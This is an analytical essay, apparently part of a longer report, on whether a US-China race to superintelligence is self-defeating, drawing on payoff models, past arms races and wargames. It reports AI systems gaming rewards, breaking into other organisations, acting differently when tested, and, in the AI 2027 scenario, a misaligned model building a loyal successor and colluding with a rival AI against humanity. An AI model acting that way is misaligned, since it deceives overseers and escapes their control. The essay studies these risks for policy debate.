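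The United States has long tried to deter an invasion without saying exactly what it would do. Hendrycks and Khoja could cite this as another case of useful vagueness. But MIRI identifies the implied red line as the start of a large-scale attack. Satellites could detect preparations for such an attack, while a laboratory could begin automated research without any comparable visible activity.

### What the threat does to the case for racing

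The threat of intervention makes racing riskier but not futile. It would be futile only if rivals could detect the decisive project in time, were almost certain of stopping it, and were willing to risk war with a nuclear power. Each of these conditions is doubtful. A leader that accepts some delay from sabotage may still finish first.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and sabotage sets it back by five, leaving it three months ahead. If it sets its rival back by five months too, its lead returns to eight months and both reach AGI later. This resembles the equilibrium in Root's model, in which each country sabotages the other. The delay could leave more time for safety work, but developers might also skip precautions to make up for lost progress. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses Tan's "suicide region" to argue that a state would rather release an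 unsafe AGI than let its rival go first. The prospect of an attack would give the leader another reason to hurry.

The added risk of war depends on what people expect AGI to do. If they expect it to bring a few profitable months, hardly any government would start a war to prevent it, so the added risk is small. If they expect it to bring domination, rivals have far more reason to attack. People who make the strongest claims for the value of winning therefore also have to accept the greatest risk of war on the way, and can't assume that a nuclear-armed rival will wait for the leader to finish.

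The leading country can reduce the danger by not overselling AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, as Mueller advises. He admits, though, that the American government influences these expectations less than companies seeking investment do. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he gives Chinese leaders a reason to prepare for intervention, whether or not he is right.

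## Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, a state has a strong reason to build it first, and its rivals have an equally strong reason to stop it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use conflicts like this one to argue that, if what supporters of a race believe is true, racing is a mistake. They don't argue that superintelligence would be decisive, and they take no position on how likely developers are to lose control of it.

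### Two beliefs and three dangers

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be bearable. It also assumes that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival, since there would be nobody to race against if rivals hadn't seen the advantage.

War is the most immediate danger, because a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy may attack first. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a leader might avoid this, each of which weakens the case for racing. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. The leader might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version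 of the argument, puts the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money. By comparison, investors have promised $100 billion to $500 billion to Stargate, an American data-centre venture. Finally, rivals might hold off because they think they can still win, but that requires a very close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Tighter security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack.

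A leader that avoids war could still lose control of its system. A superintelligence able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it, so the harm would be as large as the advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. To be decisive, the system would have to outclass rivals' AI as well as their armies. If progress were gradual, rivals would probably keep up or intervene in time, so a decisive lead requires a very rapid jump in ability. Methods that controlled the previous generation might then fail on the next, and developers would have little time to find new ones.

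The remaining danger is that the winning country keeps control of its superintelligence but its citizens lose control of their government. Whoever directed the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman would want a superintelligence to follow constitutional principles that its operators can't override, just as they want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Agreeing on those principles would take time and public debate, but a racing project would be hurried and secret. They doubt that democratic checks could restrain so much power at all, and if they are right, an American project to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

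This concentration of power is bad for most citizens, but the few people who would hold the power might welcome it. It is therefore a better reason for a legislature to restrain a race than for a president to abandon one. The leaders of an authoritarian state have reason to worry too, because the managers of their AI project might turn it against them.

### Which premises does the argument need?

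Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will do the same. They therefore think inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect.

The payoffs are only illustrative, though, and the result depends mostly on the low value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman justify this value by assuming that states want security above all. Such a state gains little from being the only owner of superintelligence if nobody else was going to build it, so even a modest chance of ruin outweighs the gain. But a government might also want faster economic growth, new medicines or power over its neighbours. If these raised the value of racing alone from 2 to 12, the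 game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

| Premise | What it supports | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would be decisive | The extreme risk of war, loss of control and tyranny | Those risks shrink, and so does the need to win |
| Rivals understand this | The risk of attack | The leader may finish undisturbed, but has nobody to beat |
| The final advance is very fast | The higher risk of losing control | Rivals probably keep up |
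| States want security above all | The low value of racing alone | A state may accept some risk for a large gain |
| Restraint encourages restraint | A stable agreement | Racing may be the better choice even if it is very dangerous |

Supporters of a race usually accept the first three premises, which makes the argument awkward for them, but they can reject the last two without contradicting themselves.

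In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the best choice depends on how the rival responds. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build the system, unless stopping would lower the chance of China going ahead to below 10 percent. The example leaves out the risk of war. If building carried a separate 15 percent risk of a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be 23.5 percent, and stopping would be safer.

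### The suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, starts from a stronger premise and reaches a stronger conclusion. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) responds to Dario Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, and its rivals would eventually give up competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse.

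Tegmark replied that an ordinary arms race at least leaves the winner ahead of the loser. In what he calls a "suicide race", both sides suffer enormous losses once either finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers will probably build AGI before they learn to control it. A few weeks later, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he applied the phrase to the programme that the US-China commission had just recommended to Congress.

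If Tegmark is right, a state has no reason to race even against a rival that is certain to continue, because finishing first would be no better than finishing second. His argument holds even if rivals don't trust each other or make a deal, but only if the winner would almost certainly lose control. If the winner had an 80 percent chance of keeping control, the race would be extremely dangerous, but a state could still gain by winning it.

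Tegmark's evidence is that alignment research has progressed more slowly than AI research. He argues that companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which may leave the models' goals unchanged, and that researchers know even less about controlling systems that combine a language model with memory and software tools. He also challenges AI companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He reasons that a company with a secret plan should share it with competitors, because it would rather lose to a controlled AGI than to an uncontrolled one. The lack of a convincing plan is good evidence that nobody has worked out how to control AGI, but weaker evidence that nobody will do so in time.

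He proposes that countries keep developing "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Governments would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they do for medicines, and AGI would stay off the market until its makers could show that it was safe. He wants that proof to be numerical. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing per hour, and nobody can offer a comparable figure for AGI.

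This would make restraint much less of a sacrifice, because countries could enjoy most of AI's benefits while they waited, perhaps for a couple of decades. But better tools can also speed up AI research, so a state that saw its rival building them could still think it was in a race.

### Why solving alignment might not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, don't assume that control will fail. They list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe:

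- a misaligned system takes power;
- people use an obedient system to seize power;
- a rival starts a preventive war;
- repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses;
- competition leads people to hand over control to AI gradually, even though each system does what its users want.

Solving alignment removes only the first of these. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the total risk would be about 23 percent, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19 percent. In reality the risks are not independent, and reducing one may even increase another, since a more obedient AI would be more useful to a dictator. Several of the remedies are political, such as laws, treaties and public debate. These take time, and faster AI research doesn't speed them up much.

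Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. The table gives one side's payoffs.

| Step | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is less likely to be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

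Only the order of the payoffs matters. Even with the dangers and the doubts about winning included, racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. This changes only in the last row, so on these payoffs the case against racing depends on cooperation being workable. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may concede too much to the case for racing, because they lower the value of a mutual race for its danger but not the value of racing alone, although a lone racer could also lose control. Taking one point off the value of racing alone for that risk would produce a trust game one step earlier.

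They decline to say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because racing makes a rival more likely to race, and a state that holds back can still deter its rival or offer it a deal.

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence. Two of them, being overtaken and provoking a war, are familiar from earlier arms races, while the loss of control is new. People who are confident of winning give little attention to the risk of being overtaken. If American pressure pushes China into a serious race for superintelligence, the United States might lose a contest that China would not otherwise have entered.

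They also worry about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several developers can go ahead without the others' consent. Even well-meaning developers will judge the danger differently, and the one that most underestimates it will act first. If five developers each independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 41 percent. A race makes this worse because developers that wait fall behind. Early success could also mislead developers. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the decades without nuclear war, which they think have made governments complacent about deterrence.

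### Does speed make control harder?

All of these arguments assume that racing raises the risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend this assumption by arguing that if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of models and use it for safety work before a more capable one arrives. A race also draws people and chips away from safety work.

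They add that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. In a model they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer is safe as long as its systems' abilities stay within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next system will fall outside that range, and monitoring can catch a system misbehaving, but neither helps much if the developer feels unable to wait.

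Developers have imperfect control over current AI systems. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 reports from OpenAI, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that models knowingly break rules to get a reward. The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious example. They also cite tests by Schoen and colleagues in 2025 and OpenAI's 2026 safety report on Astra, which indicate that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. A developer in a hurry relies heavily on such tests, so it may be least able to notice this problem when the stakes are high.

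None of these systems was superintelligent, and their developers regained control. It's also unclear from the incidents whether speed was to blame, because no comparable company was developing the same systems slowly. The pauses that followed are more informative, because OpenAI and Anthropic used them to find and fix security flaws. The extra time made their systems safer, though flaws in software are easier to find and fix than flaws in a model's goals.

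The main counterargument is that alignment research needs frontier models. Results from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and a capable model can do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher with about human-level ability and use it to align more powerful systems. If most alignment progress comes from work with frontier models, slowing AI development also slows alignment.

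That is a good argument against stopping before researchers have the systems they most need to study, but it doesn't support rushing past each new generation. Researchers need both access to a capable model and time to learn from it, so the best pace may be to reach a useful level of ability and stay there for a while, which is harder to do in a race.

### What if the rival's victory would be worse?

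Many supporters of racing accept that it is dangerous but still prefer it to letting an authoritarian state win. Superintelligence could help a dictatorship watch and manipulate its population well enough that nobody could ever overthrow it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

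An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this judgment matters. A state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at *v*. If it races, it has a 70 percent chance of finishing first, and there is a 20 percent chance that the winner, whoever it is, causes a disaster. If it shows restraint, the figures are 40 and 15 percent. The expected payoffs are:

- racing: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.56 + 0.24*v*
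- restraint: 0.85 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*) = 0.34 + 0.51*v*

Racing is better for a state when *v*, the value it places on a rival's safe win relative to its own, is below about 0.81. It should hold back if it thinks the rival's win would be 90 percent as good as its own, and race if it thinks it would be half as good. The next table shows how this break-even value changes with the risk of disaster.

| | Restraint: 20% risk | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
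|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing: 20% risk** | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| **Racing: 40% risk** | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If restraint doesn't reduce the risk at all, a state facing a 20 percent risk should race whenever it prefers its own win to its rival's. Even if restraint removes the whole risk, the state should still race when *v* is below 0.44, because holding back greatly reduces its chance of winning. At a 40 percent risk, racing makes sense only for a state that would gain little or nothing from a rival's safe win.

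The danger of tyranny at home also makes winning less valuable. If it lowers the value of the state's own safe win from 1 to 0.8, the original break-even falls from 0.81 to 0.65. Even if a Chinese victory would bring permanent dictatorship, the case for racing still depends on who would control an American superintelligence.

Compton's view corresponds to a *v* above 0, since he preferred defeat to the end of humanity. Anyone who prefers the end of humanity to defeat has a *v* below 0 and would race in every case in the table. If governments think in a similar way, as the Lowy Institute commentary predicts, proving that a race is self-defeating for humanity won't necessarily stop it.

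### Can one side's restraint lower the risk?

Restraint by one side has little effect if its rival carries on. Roussel and colleagues discuss an objection to a unilateral moratorium from the American Enterprise Institute, which cites Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

In the illustration, a state can reduce the risk only so far on its own. If the rival wins 60 percent of the time and its AI always carries a 20 percent risk, the overall risk is at least 12 percent, however careful the restrained state is. That state cannot reach the columns for 10 percent and below unless the rival also becomes more careful. Rendall and colleagues think it might, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. A state that finds a better way to align AI therefore has good reason to share it, as the United States shared information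 with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing could make both sides safer even if neither trusts the other enough to slow down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes reducing the risk by racing to build a lead, then using part of that lead to work on safety. If this cut the risk of racing in the illustration from 20 to 10 percent, racing would be safer than restraint and offer a better chance of winning. A leader with a 50 percent chance of keeping to the plan would face an average risk of 15 percent, the same as under restraint, and would be much more likely to finish first.

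The plan depends on having a lead and being willing to give up some of it for safety. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the leader could keep its lead, because a rival that is falling far behind has the most reason to steal or attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt the willingness, noting that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The companies' record is a little more encouraging, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some delay in 2026, but only after their systems had broken into other organisations.

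Alignment may also turn out to be easier than the critics fear. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to humanity's survival or that they pose none. If the risk of disaster were 2 percent with racing and 1 percent with restraint, the break-even would rise to 0.97, and almost any state that preferred to win would race. But those figures would have to include the risk of war. Good alignment doesn't remove a rival's reason to attack and might strengthen it, because a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners would be a more effective weapon.

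## What do past arms races and simulated ones show?

Whether racing is self-defeating depends partly on how governments act when they fear falling behind. Past arms races provide some evidence, and since about 2020 officials and experts have also acted out the race to AGI in role-playing games.

### A rival that had dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the physicists who pressed the US government to act, several of them refugees from Hitler, feared a German bomb. But in 1942, the year the US Army took charge of the project, German officials decided against an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb. American leaders didn't know this. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team in Strasbourg found German scientists' papers showing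 that Germany was nowhere near a weapon.

The Manhattan Project continued after Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb. It employed more than 100,000 people in 1944, and the United States was still at war with Japan. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that Germany had stopped. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test. In August, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no bomb programme close to success.

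The Americans had good reason to start, because in 1942 they could not know what Germany had decided, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. But the case counts against the comforting idea that a country will stop racing once it learns that its rival isn't. The Americans learned this late, when the project already had other uses. Gwern criticises the project's leaders for not asking, once they had no real rival, what they would do after succeeding. They did have a short-term answer, to end the war with Japan, but the American bomb also gave the Soviet Union an urgent reason to build its own.

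### What the United States did with its monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. This monopoly is the nearest precedent for a great power holding a decisive weapon that its main rival lacks.

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, though it had used the bomb against Japan, which had none. In June 1946 it proposed international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union objected, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was in place. Two years later Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly. The Americans moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but they broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union at once. Gwern says this plan might in theory have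 preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen.

Scruples were only part of the reason the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of victory, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. A leader whose superintelligence could quickly produce huge numbers of weapons would not face the same limit. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, AGI would also make the winner's monopoly last almost forever, but this assumes that AGI would give a decisive advantage, which sceptics dispute. The American monopoly therefore shows that a government can let a large temporary lead over a hostile rival run out, but it doesn't prove that a leader in AGI would hold back.

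The United States also had a shorter lead than it believed. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. It had saved time by basing its first bomb closely on the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet spies.

### The missile gap

Eight years later American analysts made the opposite mistake. After Sputnik, the first satellite, was launched in October 1957, the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, the analysts had cut their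 estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was ahead.

The build-up continued after the alarm proved false. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union, now behind, was building fast enough to overtake it. The false alarm was only one cause. The Soviet Union had also just backed down in the Cuban missile crisis and wanted to avoid doing so again. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later showed that American forecasts in those years, unlike the earlier ones, repeatedly understated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

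These errors matter for AGI because both supporters and opponents of racing rely on estimates of the Chinese programme. Supporters tend to cite past underestimates of rivals, and opponents the missile gap, but the record includes errors in both directions. It suggests that a government should choose a policy it could accept even if its estimate of its rival turned out to be badly wrong either way.

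### Britain wins a naval race

Germany began a large naval build-up in 1898. Its planner, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet that, though smaller than Britain's, would be strong enough that Britain would rather make concessions than risk fighting it. Britain instead settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and outbuilt Germany. By 1914 Britain had roughly 29 battleships and battlecruisers of the newest type to Germany's 17 or so. Germany had by then shifted its priorities towards its army.

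Britain had therefore more or less won the race before the First World War started. Its lead did not prevent the war, which grew out of a crisis in the Balkans, or stop Germany from invading Belgium. But it did let Britain blockade Germany once the war had begun. Historians still disagree about how much the naval rivalry contributed to the war by turning Britain against Germany.

The Anglo-German naval race also shows how a breakthrough can hurt the country that makes it. In December 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than existing battleships and carried far more heavy guns. It made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had the most of them. Germany laid down its first ship of the new type in 1907 and could compete on much more equal terms. A new method of training AI could have the same effect if it made the leader's older chips or data less useful. The effect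 would be weaker if only the leader could afford the new method.

### One treaty broken and one kept

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own unilaterally in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, as part of a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme existed in 1992.

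The treaty had no inspections, so the case is a strong warning against relying on unverified promises. It is also evidence against the hope that if one side holds back, the other will follow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that Soviet officials had not believed the Americans had stopped. Still, the Americans lost little by keeping their word, because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up AGI while its rival secretly continued might lose much more.

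The two governments complied much better with another agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in May 1972. It limited each side to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors at each, and two years later they cut the limit to one site. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

| Limit agreed in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Intercontinental missile launchers on land** | 1,054 | 1,618 |
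| **Missile launchers on submarines** | 710 | 950 |
| **Missile-defence interceptors** | 200 | 200 |

An agreement that limits only what rivals can count gives them a reason to compete in ways they can't monitor. The United States and the Soviet Union could check each other's missile silos by satellite, but their freeze covered launchers and not warheads. Both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads kept rising.

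The 1972 treaty on missile defence between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Under it, the two governments deliberately stayed vulnerable to each other, much as supporters of MAIM want states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Both had submarine missiles that would survive a surprise attack, which made the treaty easier to accept. Frelinger and Mueller base their idea of a more resilient AI industry on the developments that steadied this rivalry. But the two countries signed the treaty 27 years after the first atomic bomb, when they had already built enormous arsenals and come close to war over Cuba. Governments racing to AGI may not have that long to reach a similar agreement.

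### Do arms races lead to war?

Single cases can't settle whether arms races make war more likely, so political scientists have compared many disputes. Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre borrowed, examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. In 1979 he reported that disputes were far more likely to become wars if both sides had been in an arms race. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 and found a much weaker link.

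| | Disputes that followed a race or mutual build-up | Of these, became wars | Other disputes | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Much of the difference between Wallace and Diehl comes from how they counted. Wallace treated each pair of enemies in the two world wars as a separate case, so those two wars supplied most of his 23 cases. Diehl combined many of these pairs. He also required both sides to have raised military spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year for three years. A buildup could count as a race under Wallace's index even when one side did most of the arming.

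Later work has mostly found some connection between arms races and conflict. Susan Sample reported in 1997 that military build-ups made disputes more likely to escalate, but that nuclear weapons made escalation much less likely. Studies that start from disputes also miss any arms race that never produced one. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by first listing arms races between established rivals and then looking at what followed. Rivals who raced had more disputes and more wars than those who did not.

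Scholars still disagree about whether arms races cause war. Countries that expect a war buy weapons, so a race may be a symptom of the hostility that leads to war. Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cited in defence of some arming, thinks that many races wasted money, soured relations and made war more likely. But he argues that arming can still be the best choice for a state that only wants security when attack is easier than defence, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when new technology makes the leading side's existing weapons obsolete. Supporters of a race to AGI could claim that all three conditions apply.

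This evidence applies only loosely to AGI. The studies measure military budgets, which leave out most spending on AI, and include few disputes between nuclear powers. Of these findings, Sample's is the most encouraging for the United States and China, as long as AGI doesn't undermine the nuclear deterrence behind it.

### Playing out the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Four teams typically play governments, such as those of China and the United States, or leading technology companies. By 2024 its developers had drawn lessons from 43 games played over four years. They found that technology firms generally ended up racing and "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Governments that thought they were losing sometimes took military action to stop the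 leader from deploying a transformative system, which increasingly worried the developers.

Teams also competed for researchers, data and computing power. When something disrupted the chip supply, AI progress slowed but did not stop, and the game became less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these did not always hold.

The developers drew their findings from facilitators' observations rather than from an experiment. They had also designed the game to resemble a race, so it is unsurprising that players raced. Facilitators' judgments affect the results too. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An export ban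 might have that effect, but in the game it came from the moderator's judgment rather than from anything the Chinese government had done.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and address a narrower question. In each one, 10 to 16 people play the US president's senior security advisers for two hours and respond to a crisis that unfolds in two turns. Around the time the first report came out in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven says the aim is to prepare for a crisis, not to predict one.

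*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the AGI race. Intelligence agencies tell the players that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

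So people gave opposite advice in response to the same news, depending on what they already believed about AGI. This supports Mueller's view that the danger depends largely on leaders' expectations. It provides little evidence about whether China would start such a programme, because the designers made that the premise.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world. Players said that if China had been behind the attack, it would be an act of war, and the United States would have to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they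 wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, but they recognised that the government could hardly do both.

This is useful evidence about the danger that a government might prepare for war with the country whose help it needs. But the four runs involved only 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control because its consequences could be so large, not because the exercise showed it was likely. Nobody played China, so the players never found out whether China would accept their offers of cooperation or believe their threats. Other RAND scenarios have less to do with racing. In *Infinite Potential*, for instance, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

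The designers of a simulated race influence its outcome through their choices, and this is easiest to see when they change one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, runs a tabletop exercise in which one player acts as the AI and draws its goals at random, so the AI may or may not be aligned. One participant tried two versions. In the first, a competent US president who took the danger seriously led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent and worried government, the American companies and other players behaved much as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily. Two games are weak evidence, and the draw of goals may have affected the results, but the designers had decided beforehand which government would be cautious.

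### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. The story splits when OpenBrain is about two months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and its staff find evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after superficial fixes because it fears DeepCent. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese AIs strike a sham peace deal, and the AIs kill humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. The US government gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power, which keeps it ahead during this work. Humanity survives, but a small committee has enormous power over the superintelligence.

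The writers chose each step, so neither ending is evidence of what would happen. The scenario does show what they think a successful slowdown would need: a warning sign that staff notice, a lead large enough to allow a delay, and a government able to hold back domestic competitors. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shortens the lead. It notes that several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, and describes an OpenBrain with two strong competitors only a month behind. With rivals that close, a company that stopped to rebuild its main system could lose its lead within weeks.

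### Where AGI differs

In the historical cases, governments owned or ordered the weapons they raced to build. The Washington Times (2025) notes that companies may reach AGI before any government does. Truman knew he had a nuclear monopoly and could decide what to do with it, but a president might first hear of AGI from a company asking for help, as in Two Moonshots. Companies can also restrain themselves without a government order, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses in 2026.

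AI is easier to copy than an atomic bomb. Even with Fuchs's help, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. A trained model needs only chips to run, and its developer may publish it. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which senior officials played a cabinet dealing with criminals who were exploiting a government-backed model. When a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safety constraints, the officials lost their leverage over the first developer.

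Satellite photographs ended fears of a missile gap by letting American analysts count Soviet missiles, but AI capabilities cannot be counted this way. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions based on standard AI tests were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could, for example, automate much of research or operate alone for long periods. They also warned against describing the competition between the United States and China as a simple or symmetric race.

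The greatest difference is the risk of losing control, which has no close precedent in these races. The nearest parallel is Sverdlovsk, where anthrax from a secret Soviet programme killed Soviet citizens. The government hid the cause and continued the work. It could do so because anthrax does not spread easily from person to person, so the outbreak ended. If a superintelligence escaped, those responsible might not be able to cover it up and carry on.

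## Could one side slow down without losing its lead?

A government that fears losing control of AI could slow down its own companies without waiting for a treaty. The United States is in the lead. Whether it could slow down and stay ahead depends on how far behind China is, and on whether China would keep going at the same speed.

### How far behind is China?

Since 2023 the most capable model has always been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a single index of ability. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

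Chinese models lag less on tests whose questions are public. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to.

Other estimates compare the two countries only indirectly, by measuring how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models. People often treat this lag as China's because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model trailed by six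 to seven months on cybersecurity. These figures don't count any better model that a Chinese company keeps to itself.

Some reports give the lead as a gap in scores instead of months. Futurism cites a Stanford report in which the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Converting that lead into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

A government that plans to slow down needs to know how long its rival will take to catch up, which researchers seldom estimate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago American models were as good as China's are now from how long China will take to reach today's American level. Nearly all estimates measure the first, because the second requires a forecast. If China is running short of chips, it could need a year to make the progress that American companies made in seven months.

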